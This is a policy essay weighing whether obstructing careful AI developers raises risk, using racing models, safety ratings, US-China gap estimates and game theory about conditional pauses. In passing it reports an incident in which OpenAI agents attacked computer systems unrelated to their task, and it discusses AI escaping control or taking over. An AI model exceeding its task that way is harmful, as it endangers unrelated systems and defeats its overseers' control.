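The "race to the top" is the more hopeful part of Anthropic's argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described it as a middle way between building AI recklessly fast and leaving it to others, including authoritarian governments. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He denied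 that the idea means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He also thought it works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, so protesters who made Anthropic lose its lead would weaken this influence but not end it.

There is some evidence for this kind of influence. Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this sort, and Williams and Freund counted 11 others that had since adopted similar ones. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union also drew on these frameworks. But companies can copy weaker commitments as easily as stronger ones, and Williams and Freund worried that others would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own.

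### A worked example of total risk

Some invented numbers make it easier to see when obstruction would do harm. Suppose that the risk of disaster is 20% if company A is the first to build a dangerous system, and 40% if any other company is. A has a 50% chance of being first. The total risk is then:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%

Protesters obstruct A, and its chance of being first falls to 40%:

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 40% = 32%

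Obstruction has added two percentage points to the risk. It may also have delayed the system, and people may have used the extra time to make AI safer. Obstruction reduces the overall risk only if the delay lowers it by more than two points.

The increase is the drop in A's chances (ten points) multiplied by the difference in risk between A and the others (20 points). If the difference were only four points, obstruction would add 0.4 points. If A's good example also keeps its competitors careful, obstruction adds more risk. For example, if the risk from the others rises from 40% to 42% once A falls back, the total is 33.2%, so the delay would have to lower the risk by more than 3.2 points.

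Amodei wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Suppose, again only for illustration, that two years would halve the 30% risk at a steady rate. Each month of delay would then reduce the risk by about 0.6 points, and a little over three months would make up for the two points. However, Amodei was thinking of a coordinated slowdown in which the companies would use the time well. A month in which one company struggles to work and the rest carry on would probably reduce the risk by less. In the arrival-time model, slowing one company also can't gain more time than its lead, unless its rivals depend on copying it. If A is only a month ahead, obstructing it would probably increase the risk on these numbers.

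The blockades so far have been too brief to change either the date or the odds, so this calculation matters only if such protests grow large enough to slow a company noticeably.

Now reverse the example. There are only two companies, A and the less careful B, and the protesters obstruct B. Its chance of being first falls from 50% to 40%, and A's rises to 60%:

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 40% = 28%

The risk falls by two points even if the system arrives no later. So anyone who opposes blockading a careful company for this reason has to admit that blockading a careless one could be a good idea. But the effect on risk depends on who gains the ten points B loses. Suppose there is also a company C, whose system would carry a 60% risk, and that C had almost no chance of being first until protesters obstructed B. If all ten points go to C, the total risk rises to 32%. On these numbers, protesters need to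 know how careful a company is and who would take its place.

### A model of racing teams

In the example, each company's level of care is fixed, but a company may take fewer precautions when a rival is close. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier developers said that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing the whole field.

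*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this pressure mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI is safe, so a team that wins with *s* = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

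A team receives 1 if it wins with a safe AI, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. It receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, if another team wins safely. When *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, they find a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If enmity, *e*, is 1, the second team gets nothing from losing, so it will drop all its precautions if that gives it any hope of winning. The leader's safety level then can't exceed Δ, or the other team would overtake it. When enmity is lower, the second team has less reason to take risks, because it gets something if the leader wins safely. In the safest stable outcome, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1.

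More teams usually make the race more dangerous. If capabilities are random, the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability when there are ten teams than when there are two, so the leader has less room to take precautions without being overtaken. The exceptions are mainly cases where teams hardly mind losing and skill matters much more than risk-taking.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information could raise the risk. When no team knows any capability, even its own, all of them choose the same safety level, *μ*/(*ne*), where *n* is the number of teams and the maximum is again 1. With *μ* and *e* both set to 1, the average risk of disaster is as follows:

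| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Once everyone can see that a race is close, the leader abandons nearly all its precautions. A leader that can see it is comfortably ahead takes more care, but on average this doesn't make up for the care lost in close races.

Now suppose that protesters obstruct a leader that is ahead by 0.6, with *e* still at 1 and all capabilities known. At first, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the risk is 40%. If it loses 0.2 of its lead, its safety level drops to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%. The leader still wins, so the added risk comes entirely from its hurrying, not from a greater chance that a careless rival comes first. But a leader ahead by 1.4 could lose the same 0.2 and still take every precaution.

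The model doesn't include a careful company, so this result supports Anthropic's argument less than it seems to. All the teams have the same values, and whichever is ahead takes precautions only because its lead allows it to. If protesters instead set the leader back by 1.4, its rival would be ahead by 0.8 and the risk would be only 20%, half of what it was at the start. In this model, the risk depends on the size of the gap, regardless of which team leads. Protesters could also make the race safer by obstructing the second team, which would widen the gap, even though this wouldn't gain any time in the arrival-time model.

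The model also leaves out time, so a delay that affects every team equally has no value in it, although many protesters mainly want more time. The teams can't reach an agreement, and no government can impose a minimum level of safety. Precautions only put a team at a disadvantage, whereas Amodei thinks that they help to attract staff and customers. The model also makes the optimistic assumption that every team judges the risk correctly. And because the winner takes everything, the leader has no better use for a large lead than safety, but a real company might prefer to use it to make money.

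### How much safer the careful company is

The objection depends on the obstructed company being much safer than the competitors that gain. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, published an edition of its AI Safety Index, for which a panel of experts graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five, including Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, got about a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than humans.

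Earlier that year, SaferAI, a French non-profit, had rated how well five developers managed risk. It gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and considered all of them weak. Anthropic and OpenAI were the best of the group in both comparisons. Google was slightly behind Meta in SaferAI's ratings but close to the top in the other comparison.

So it matters a lot which company gains. If protesters slowed Anthropic, these scores give little reason to expect much more danger if OpenAI benefited, but more reason to worry if xAI did. However, the scores are based on published policies and current practices, and don't measure the probability of disaster. A company with twice the score is not necessarily half as dangerous, and if none of these companies can control a system much smarter than people, the differences in their scores might not matter at all.

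Both comparisons predate the policy change of February 2026. More recently, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. A company can have the best safety policies in the industry and still act recklessly. The institute's index gives companies credit for their policies, while its criticism in November was about the race.

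Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the supposedly careful company, has also played down the differences. In September he discussed an incident in which a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought it would be a mistake to dismiss this as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. His admission deserves some weight, since it would have suited him to blame a competitor.

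In the same essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and that work has since begun. This could eventually provide much better evidence than published policies do. But evaluators with access to only one company can't compare it with its rivals, so the rivals would have to admit evaluators too.

### The careful company's own word

Any developer can claim to be the careful one. Suppose three companies each believe the risk is 20% if they come first and 40% if another company does. Each will conclude that obstructing it would make the world more dangerous, and at least two of them must be wrong, though all three could be sincere. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose founders worried about leaving powerful AI to Google, and several of its senior staff later left to found Anthropic because they wanted to take more care. Both times,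 people who feared a race added a competitor to it. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, with the same settings as before and all capabilities known, going from two teams to three raises the average risk from 67% to 75%.

George could rely on an older colleague who knew the other candidate and didn't want the job himself. Anthropic has to judge its competitors itself, and it has a stake in the answer. Under its policy, it may go ahead with a dangerous model partly on the ground that other developers' models already impose similar risks. If it does, it must publish what it knows about how its abilities and safeguards compare with theirs. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must also approve the decision. These checks are useful, but the company still makes the comparison. Outside reviewers have to look at its risk reports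 only in limited circumstances, and Williams and Freund concluded that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework".

The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down, and that it was preparing its share sale while boasting of a $30 trillion market. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. A company in this position would probably warn about less careful rivals whether or not the warning was true, so the warning is very weak evidence. It would be more credible if the company gave up something valuable for safety when its rivals hadn't, and Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model is a modest example.

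Even if Anthropic is the most careful developer, it may raise the risk by making the whole field faster. In the worked example, obstructing A raises the risk by two points because a less careful company becomes more likely to build the first dangerous system. But if A's progress has been speeding up its competitors, obstructing it might also delay that system by six months, whoever builds it. If each month of delay lowers the risk by about 0.6 points, six months lowers it by nearly four, and the protesters' obstruction reduces the risk overall. A delay of only one month would be too short to offset the two-point increase.

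Amodei said in September that calls for a pause made little sense to him in 2023, when AI models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now believes that researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, and that companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. If he is right, each month that the field loses because of Anthropic's speed does more harm now than it did in 2023.

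## The objection that foreign developers gain

The competitors in the last two sections were mostly American companies, which protesters could also blockade and American lawmakers could regulate. Neither group can reach developers in China, such as Moonshot AI in Beijing and DeepSeek in Hangzhou. Activists who sit down in a doorway in San Francisco or London may get a ticket and a court date, but anyone who tried this in China would risk much harsher punishment.

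A protest movement can put pressure on developers only in countries that tolerate protest, so the more it achieves, the more it slows those countries alone. If it won the American ban on recursive self-improvement that demonstrators at Anthropic demanded in November, the ban would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but not developers abroad. An authoritarian government could then end up with the most powerful AI in the world.

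Amodei made this argument in both of his 2026 essays on slowing down. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argued in the September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese ones. He warned that if China took the lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks of losing control that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In November, he gave a similar reason for opposing a pause: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

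The US government puts it more strongly. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk of AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. A country can have the best model and still be behind in robotics or in the manufacturing needed to build drones. Bauschard also complains that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes that China's AI would stay obedient. That is a little unfair, since Amodei mentioned both possibilities. Amodei's contrast between careful American companies and careless Chinese ones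 is a weaker part of his case, given the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that he discussed in the same essay. If nobody can control the first dangerous system, a protester who fears extinction has little reason to prefer an American one.

### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares when American and Chinese models reached similar scores. It found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Its data run to at least December 2025.

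The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result with a method borrowed from school exams. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. It treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

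p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model therefore succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its published scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

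DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both solved 96% of the problems from one mathematics competition. On a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek's model 44%. Developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to public tests but not to unpublished ones. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, which limits any bias an American agency might have toward finding an American lead.

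Some reports describe the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October it was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages are differences in performance and don't convert directly into months. Two models may score within 3% of each other because they are almost equally good, or because the test is too easy to separate them.

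Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones also depend on which models are compared and when. Developers release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that it can be compared with the American model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth line through all the American scores. In Epoch AI's data, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025. OpenAI's o3, released in April, had scored 146.8, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March, had scored 144.0. Qwen3 was therefore three or four months behind, depending on the comparison. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December, scored slightly lower than Qwen3 and was more than seven months behind American models of about the same ability.

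Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been four months behind closed ones on its general index, on average, since January 2026. This gap is a rough guide to China's position because Moonshot's Kimi K3 was probably both the best open model and the best Chinese one in July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). In cybersecurity, the best open model was six to seven months behind, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest leading models. Its overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

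The gap between American and Chinese models may now be growing. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put it at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and linked it to export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models. Published comparisons also leave out models that companies haven't released. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the American lead is larger than those comparisons show.

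### How much of the lead a blockade could use up

A lead of seven months is about 5,000 hours. The November blockade lasted two and a half hours, so even if it had stopped all work at Anthropic, it would have used up about one two-thousandth of that lead. If protesters instead closed Anthropic's offices for one working day every week for a year, and nobody worked from home or caught up later, the company would lose a fifth of its working time, or about two and a half months.

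Protests against Anthropic alone would delay only Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic would reach some dangerous capability in month 12, another American company in month 14, and the best Chinese company in month 19. If protesters delayed Anthropic by a year, the other American company would get there first, five months before the Chinese one. For the Chinese company to be first, protesters would have to delay Anthropic by more than seven months and the other American company by more than five.

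The objection that China would gain is therefore much weaker against blockading one company than against the law many of the protesters want, which would stop every American company. A blockade would hardly help China while other American companies remained ahead, but such a law could help it a great deal.

### How much Chinese progress depends on American progress

If every American company halted, Chinese developers might take longer than seven months to catch up, because some of their progress comes from American work and they would have less new American work to draw on.

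One way they get it is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A developer asks an American model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. This saves a lot of work, but the copies get better only if the American models do. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic wrote that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power. Chinese developers stayed close to the frontier anyway, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic blamed systematic distillation, along with smuggled chips and the use of foreign data centres. Anthropic sells the models it says others are copying, so it has an interest in this explanation, although independent forecasters also think distillation matters.

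Chinese developers also use methods that American researchers discovered, which they learn from published papers or steal. A slower American industry would again give them less to copy. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, attributes much of China's progress to distillation and American algorithms.

Theft of a finished model could make the lead almost irrelevant. Somebody who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without training it. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to protect their weights against a determined government. If they race to build AI more capable than people, China could have the same AI almost immediately after. If they slowed down and used the time to improve their security, they might have a larger lead when it matters most.

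Chips are different, because export controls limit China's supply however fast American companies work. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Huawei, China's main alternative to the American chip designer Nvidia, was expected to reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026, according to an analysis in Anthropic's paper, reported by The Decoder. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic at a US Senate hearing, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Some chips still get past the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

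Slowing American companies would therefore slow Chinese developers too, because they would have less to gain from distilling American models, copying American methods or stealing weights. It would not slow them through the chip controls, though the controls make it harder for Chinese competitors to get chips that a halted American company no longer needs. But if only Anthropic slowed down, Chinese developers could distil from OpenAI or Google, so a blockade of one company would do little to slow China.

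The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind, but would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. We can work out what this implies with a simple model. Let *L* be the lead in months, and let *r* be the pace of Chinese progress without new American work, as a fraction of its present pace. Chinese developers then catch up after *L*/*r* months:

| Lead | Same pace | Two thirds of the pace | Half the pace | One third of the pace |
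|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |

The estimate of a year is right only if Chinese progress slows to between a third and two thirds of its present pace. It probably wouldn't slow immediately, because Chinese developers could keep distilling from existing American models. They might also try harder once they saw a chance to win.

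### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

If China would need about a year to catch up, America's lead would allow at most about one year of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted for safety work, and only if the United States gave up nearly all of that lead. Amodei wants to protect the lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on smuggling and restricting China's remote use of foreign data centres. He also wants the two countries to coordinate on safety, to the extent that they can verify each other's compliance.

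In July 2026 the AI Futures Project argued that the United States should slow its own companies even without an international agreement. The group said China might do the same, because it also wants AI to be safe. American officials would learn how to manage a slowdown, which would help if an agreement became possible later. And if China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again. As an illustration, the group supposed that developing AI at full speed carried a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and that careful American regulation might reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead. The risk that remains in this example shows why the group didn't think domestic rules were enough.

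At that point the group disagreed about whether aggressive slowing should start immediately. By December its view was firmer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, set out a plan with three steps:

1. The United States pauses AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious.
2. It then tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
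3. If the talks fail and the CCP seems determined to race whatever happens, the United States resumes development as slowly as it can without losing to China, and looks for ways to slow China down.

Amodei, by contrast, dismissed a pause in November. But on 7 December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support one if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

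Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and reads Amodei as believing that the United States alone could probably make the risk very small. If Lifland is right, protecting a lead of a few months mostly affects which country has the catastrophe. If a year or so of careful work would be enough, the lead is valuable, and using it up before the most dangerous models arrive could be a serious mistake.

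They also seem to disagree about what would bring China to an agreement. Lifland hopes that a pause would show good faith, but Bessent said in June that China was willing to discuss AI precisely because the United States was ahead. If he is right, a pause would gradually weaken America's bargaining position, and China could prolong the talks until it caught up. Lifland's third step would offer some protection against this if American officials noticed in time and could restart the work quickly. On the other hand, it is hard to persuade another country to slow down while one's own companies are going as fast as they can.

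### Chinese positions and the talks in 2026

Chinese officials have supported cooperation on AI, but they have also talked about developing it. After President Trump visited China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two countries, as major AI powers, should work together on both developing and governing AI. This account comes from *美财长大放厥词* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) whose headline accuses US Treasury Secretary Bessent of talking wildly. Guo left plenty of room for joint safety rules but did not offer to slow development.

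Amodei's September essay drew criticism in China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted three researchers who accused Amodei of wanting cooperation and containment at once. One of them, Xiang Ligang, pointed out that Amodei accepts that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

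State media had their own reasons to attack the essay, but Xiang's complaint is reasonable. Amodei was asking China to help slow the race while the United States would work to weaken China's position. We can't infer from China's rejection of that offer whether it would accept a slowdown that bound both sides equally.

The talks have so far done more to improve communication than to restrain AI development. Trump and President Xi agreed in September to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, although Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, shortly before another meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen, Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*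 (2026). The dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Shared testing methods could still make a later agreement between the United States and China easier, since neither country will accept limits it can't check. But a protester who wants American companies to stop next year can't count on China stopping too.

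### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

In 2025 the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh criticised talk of an AI race between the United States and China for helping to create the race it describes. If American officials say that whoever builds powerful AI first will dominate the world, Chinese officials have a strong reason to try to build it first. American officials can then point to China's efforts as proof that they were right.

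American policy partly supports this criticism. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a concern about China in particular. The United States then set out to help its companies reach AGI while holding China back, beginning with sweeping export controls in October 2022. Trump's remark about guardrails suggests that fear of losing the race also makes American leaders less willing to regulate AI at home.

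A large American lead could be dangerous too. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if China's leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American work before it was too late.

None of this shows that China would stop if Americans talked differently. Chinese companies want customers and prestige, as American ones do, and China Daily reported approvingly that the gap had narrowed. But critics of the protests can't treat China's determination to race as fixed if American policy is partly responsible for it. An American law that slowed the leading companies might give Chinese officials some reason to think that the United States was not racing for dominance. A protest by a few dozen people in a doorway is unlikely to persuade them of that.

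## The reply that protest aims at rules and norms

The three objections all assume that protesters obstruct a company to slow it down. Protesters who want a rule or norm for every developer can agree that OpenAI's rivals would carry on if OpenAI stopped, since that is why the rule or norm has to cover all of them.

### Stopping the work or changing the rules

Not everyone who has obstructed AI companies sees protest as a way to change rules and norms. In October 2024 Stop AI wrote that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading AI companies' offices and data centres. The organiser who announced the group's first sit-in expected much less, and thought that many other communities would also have to restrict the data, work, uses and hardware that AI depends on. According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer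 Rhetoric*, Stop AI later described its actions against OpenAI as an attempt to slow the company down.

Other groups treat companies mainly as places to make demands. In February 2026 more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to Google's and Meta's, and asked the heads of the leading companies to publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026), whose British branch helped organise the march, described this as the first step towards binding international regulation. In October, demonstrators outside OpenAI's headquarters wanted Congress to regulate AI, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026).

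Direct disobedience is an attempt to stop the harm itself, while indirect disobedience means breaking a law to change opinion, policy or other people's conduct. A blockade can be either, depending on what its participants hope to achieve, and some hope for both. Wynd Kaufmyn belonged to a group that wanted to slow OpenAI down, but when her trial began, she said she was "just focused on getting the message out", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

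Replaceability is a serious problem for a blockade meant to stop work directly. But a blockade that helps bring about a rule for every company can cause a delay much longer than the blockade itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a blockade raises the chance of a law by one in a thousand, and that the law would delay dangerous AI by a year. The expected delay is then almost nine hours. The November blockade of Anthropic lasted two and a half hours and could not have caused that much delay directly. However, a protest that annoyed legislators could make the law less likely.

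Replaceability still matters to people who want new rules. An American law might leave Chinese developers free to continue, and a long blockade could help a company's rivals until the rule arrived. It also matters what protesters ask the company to do in the meantime. Guido Reichstadter's 2025 letter asked Dario Amodei to stop Anthropic's work and do everything in his power to stop the global race. If Amodei was unwilling, Reichstadter wanted him to explain in person what gave him the right to endanger society, according to California Insider. If Amodei had agreed to stop but failed to persuade anyone else, Anthropic would have paused unilaterally, and its competitors could have taken its place.

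### The demand for a conditional pause

Stop the AI Race tries to avoid this problem by asking each company to stop only if the others do. The demand at the July march in San Francisco was that every "major AI lab CEO must publicly commit to pausing frontier model development", but only "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same" (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*).

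Sloan wrote that he would not have joined a march against AI in general, but he joined this one because it had an objective that the companies could conceivably meet. A demand that takes competition into account may therefore attract people who would never support shutting one company down.

Stop The AI Race accepts much of what its critics say about competitors. It wrote in its invitation to an earlier march, held in March 2026, that "slowing down requires coordination, not unilateral action" and that independent auditors should check that every company complied.

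The March invitation made each lab's promise conditional on a halt by "every other lab in the world", so one obscure lab that kept going could have released all the others from their promises. The July version covers only major labs, but it could still leave them all waiting for one another. If Anthropic will pause once OpenAI has paused, and OpenAI will pause once Anthropic has, both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking a promise. During his 2025 hunger strike, Michaël Trazzi asked Google DeepMind to halt if the other major companies *agreed* to do so, which avoids the deadlock because companies can agree before any of them stops. A common starting date would also avoid it.

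### A game with two companies

A simple game shows why a promise of this kind could help. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. The scores measure how much each company likes the result, including its safety as well as its profits:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | 2 each |

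Both companies like a joint pause best. But if A pauses and B doesn't, A gets its worst result, so whether A should pause depends on how much it trusts B to do the same.

Let *p* be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will pause. If A pauses, it can expect a score of 4*p*. If it races, it can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Pausing is at least as good when:

4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3

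Suppose A thinks B has a 50% chance of pausing. A expects 2 from pausing and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If B makes a public promise and A's estimate rises to 70%, A expects 2.8 from pausing and 2.7 from racing, so it pauses. The promise only has to lift A's confidence above two thirds, so it can work without being completely reliable.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In the story behind the name, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each is tempted to leave and catch a hare because the others might leave first.

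If the reward for racing while the other company pauses rises from 3 to 5, A still gets 4*p* from pausing, but racing now gives it 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is always more. Even if A were certain that B would pause, it would race and get 5 instead of 4. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred a joint pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it, because each company has a reason to break its own and expects the other to do the same.

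A government can solve this by enforcing a fine on any company that races. If the fine takes more than 1 point off a company's score, racing against a company that has paused scores less than 4, so the game becomes a stag hunt again and trust becomes useful. With a fine worth 1.5 points, for example, A should pause if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do so. If the fine is worth more than 2 points, A should pause whatever B does.

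Auditors could help even without a fine, if a company that learns its rival is cheating can start racing too. Suppose the companies agree to pause for a year and their scores build up evenly over that time. A cheat earns 5 points a year until the auditors expose it, and 2 points a year once both companies are racing. If the auditors take eight months, the cheat ends up with 4 points, the same as if it had kept its promise. If they expose it sooner, it ends up with fewer. The auditors would have to be much faster if a short secret head start could decide the race.

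A pause also becomes harder to arrange as the number of companies grows. Suppose A's pause is worthwhile only if all its rivals pause, and each rival decides independently. If A has two rivals and each is 80% likely to pause, the chance that both do is 64%, so A should race. With five rivals, each would have to be about 92% likely to pause for A to pause too. The demand covers every major laboratory in the world, so the pause it calls for would be more useful than a narrower one but is less likely to happen.

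### Which game the companies describe

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says that AI may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but any company that slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits a stag hunt as well as it fits a prisoner's dilemma. In both games, pausing alone is the worst outcome and a joint pause is better than a race. Only in a prisoner's dilemma would a company still want to race if it knew for certain that its competitors had stopped.

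If the companies mean what they say, they are in a stag hunt. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that pacing development as models became more capable was "in everyone's interest". Some of his staff went further. Axios quoted one of them, Leo Gao, who compared a coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that people had to coordinate to survive it. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a debate within OpenAI about how fast the race could safely go.

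However, a company that intended to cheat would also say that it wanted everybody to pause. What the companies ask for is probably better evidence than what they say they would do. Fortune's July 2026 report on the call for a slowdown found that they wanted neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. In a passage that Sloan quotes, Anthropic also wanted assurance that nobody could use a joint slowdown to "jump ahead in secret". Companies that ask for this much checking must think that at least one competitor would prefer to keep racing while the others paused.

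One such competitor is enough to prevent a pause. If racing alone is worth 5 to B but only 3 to A, B always races. A can see this, so it races too, even though it doesn't want to cheat. Each American company could sincerely want a joint pause and still refuse to stop because it expects xAI or DeepSeek to continue.

How careful a company thinks it is also matters. A developer that considered its own AI nearly as dangerous as everyone else's would gain little by being the only one still working, but one that thought itself unusually careful might believe the world would be best off if its rivals stopped while it continued. Several developers seem to believe they are the careful one, and that belief can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma without anyone acting in bad faith.

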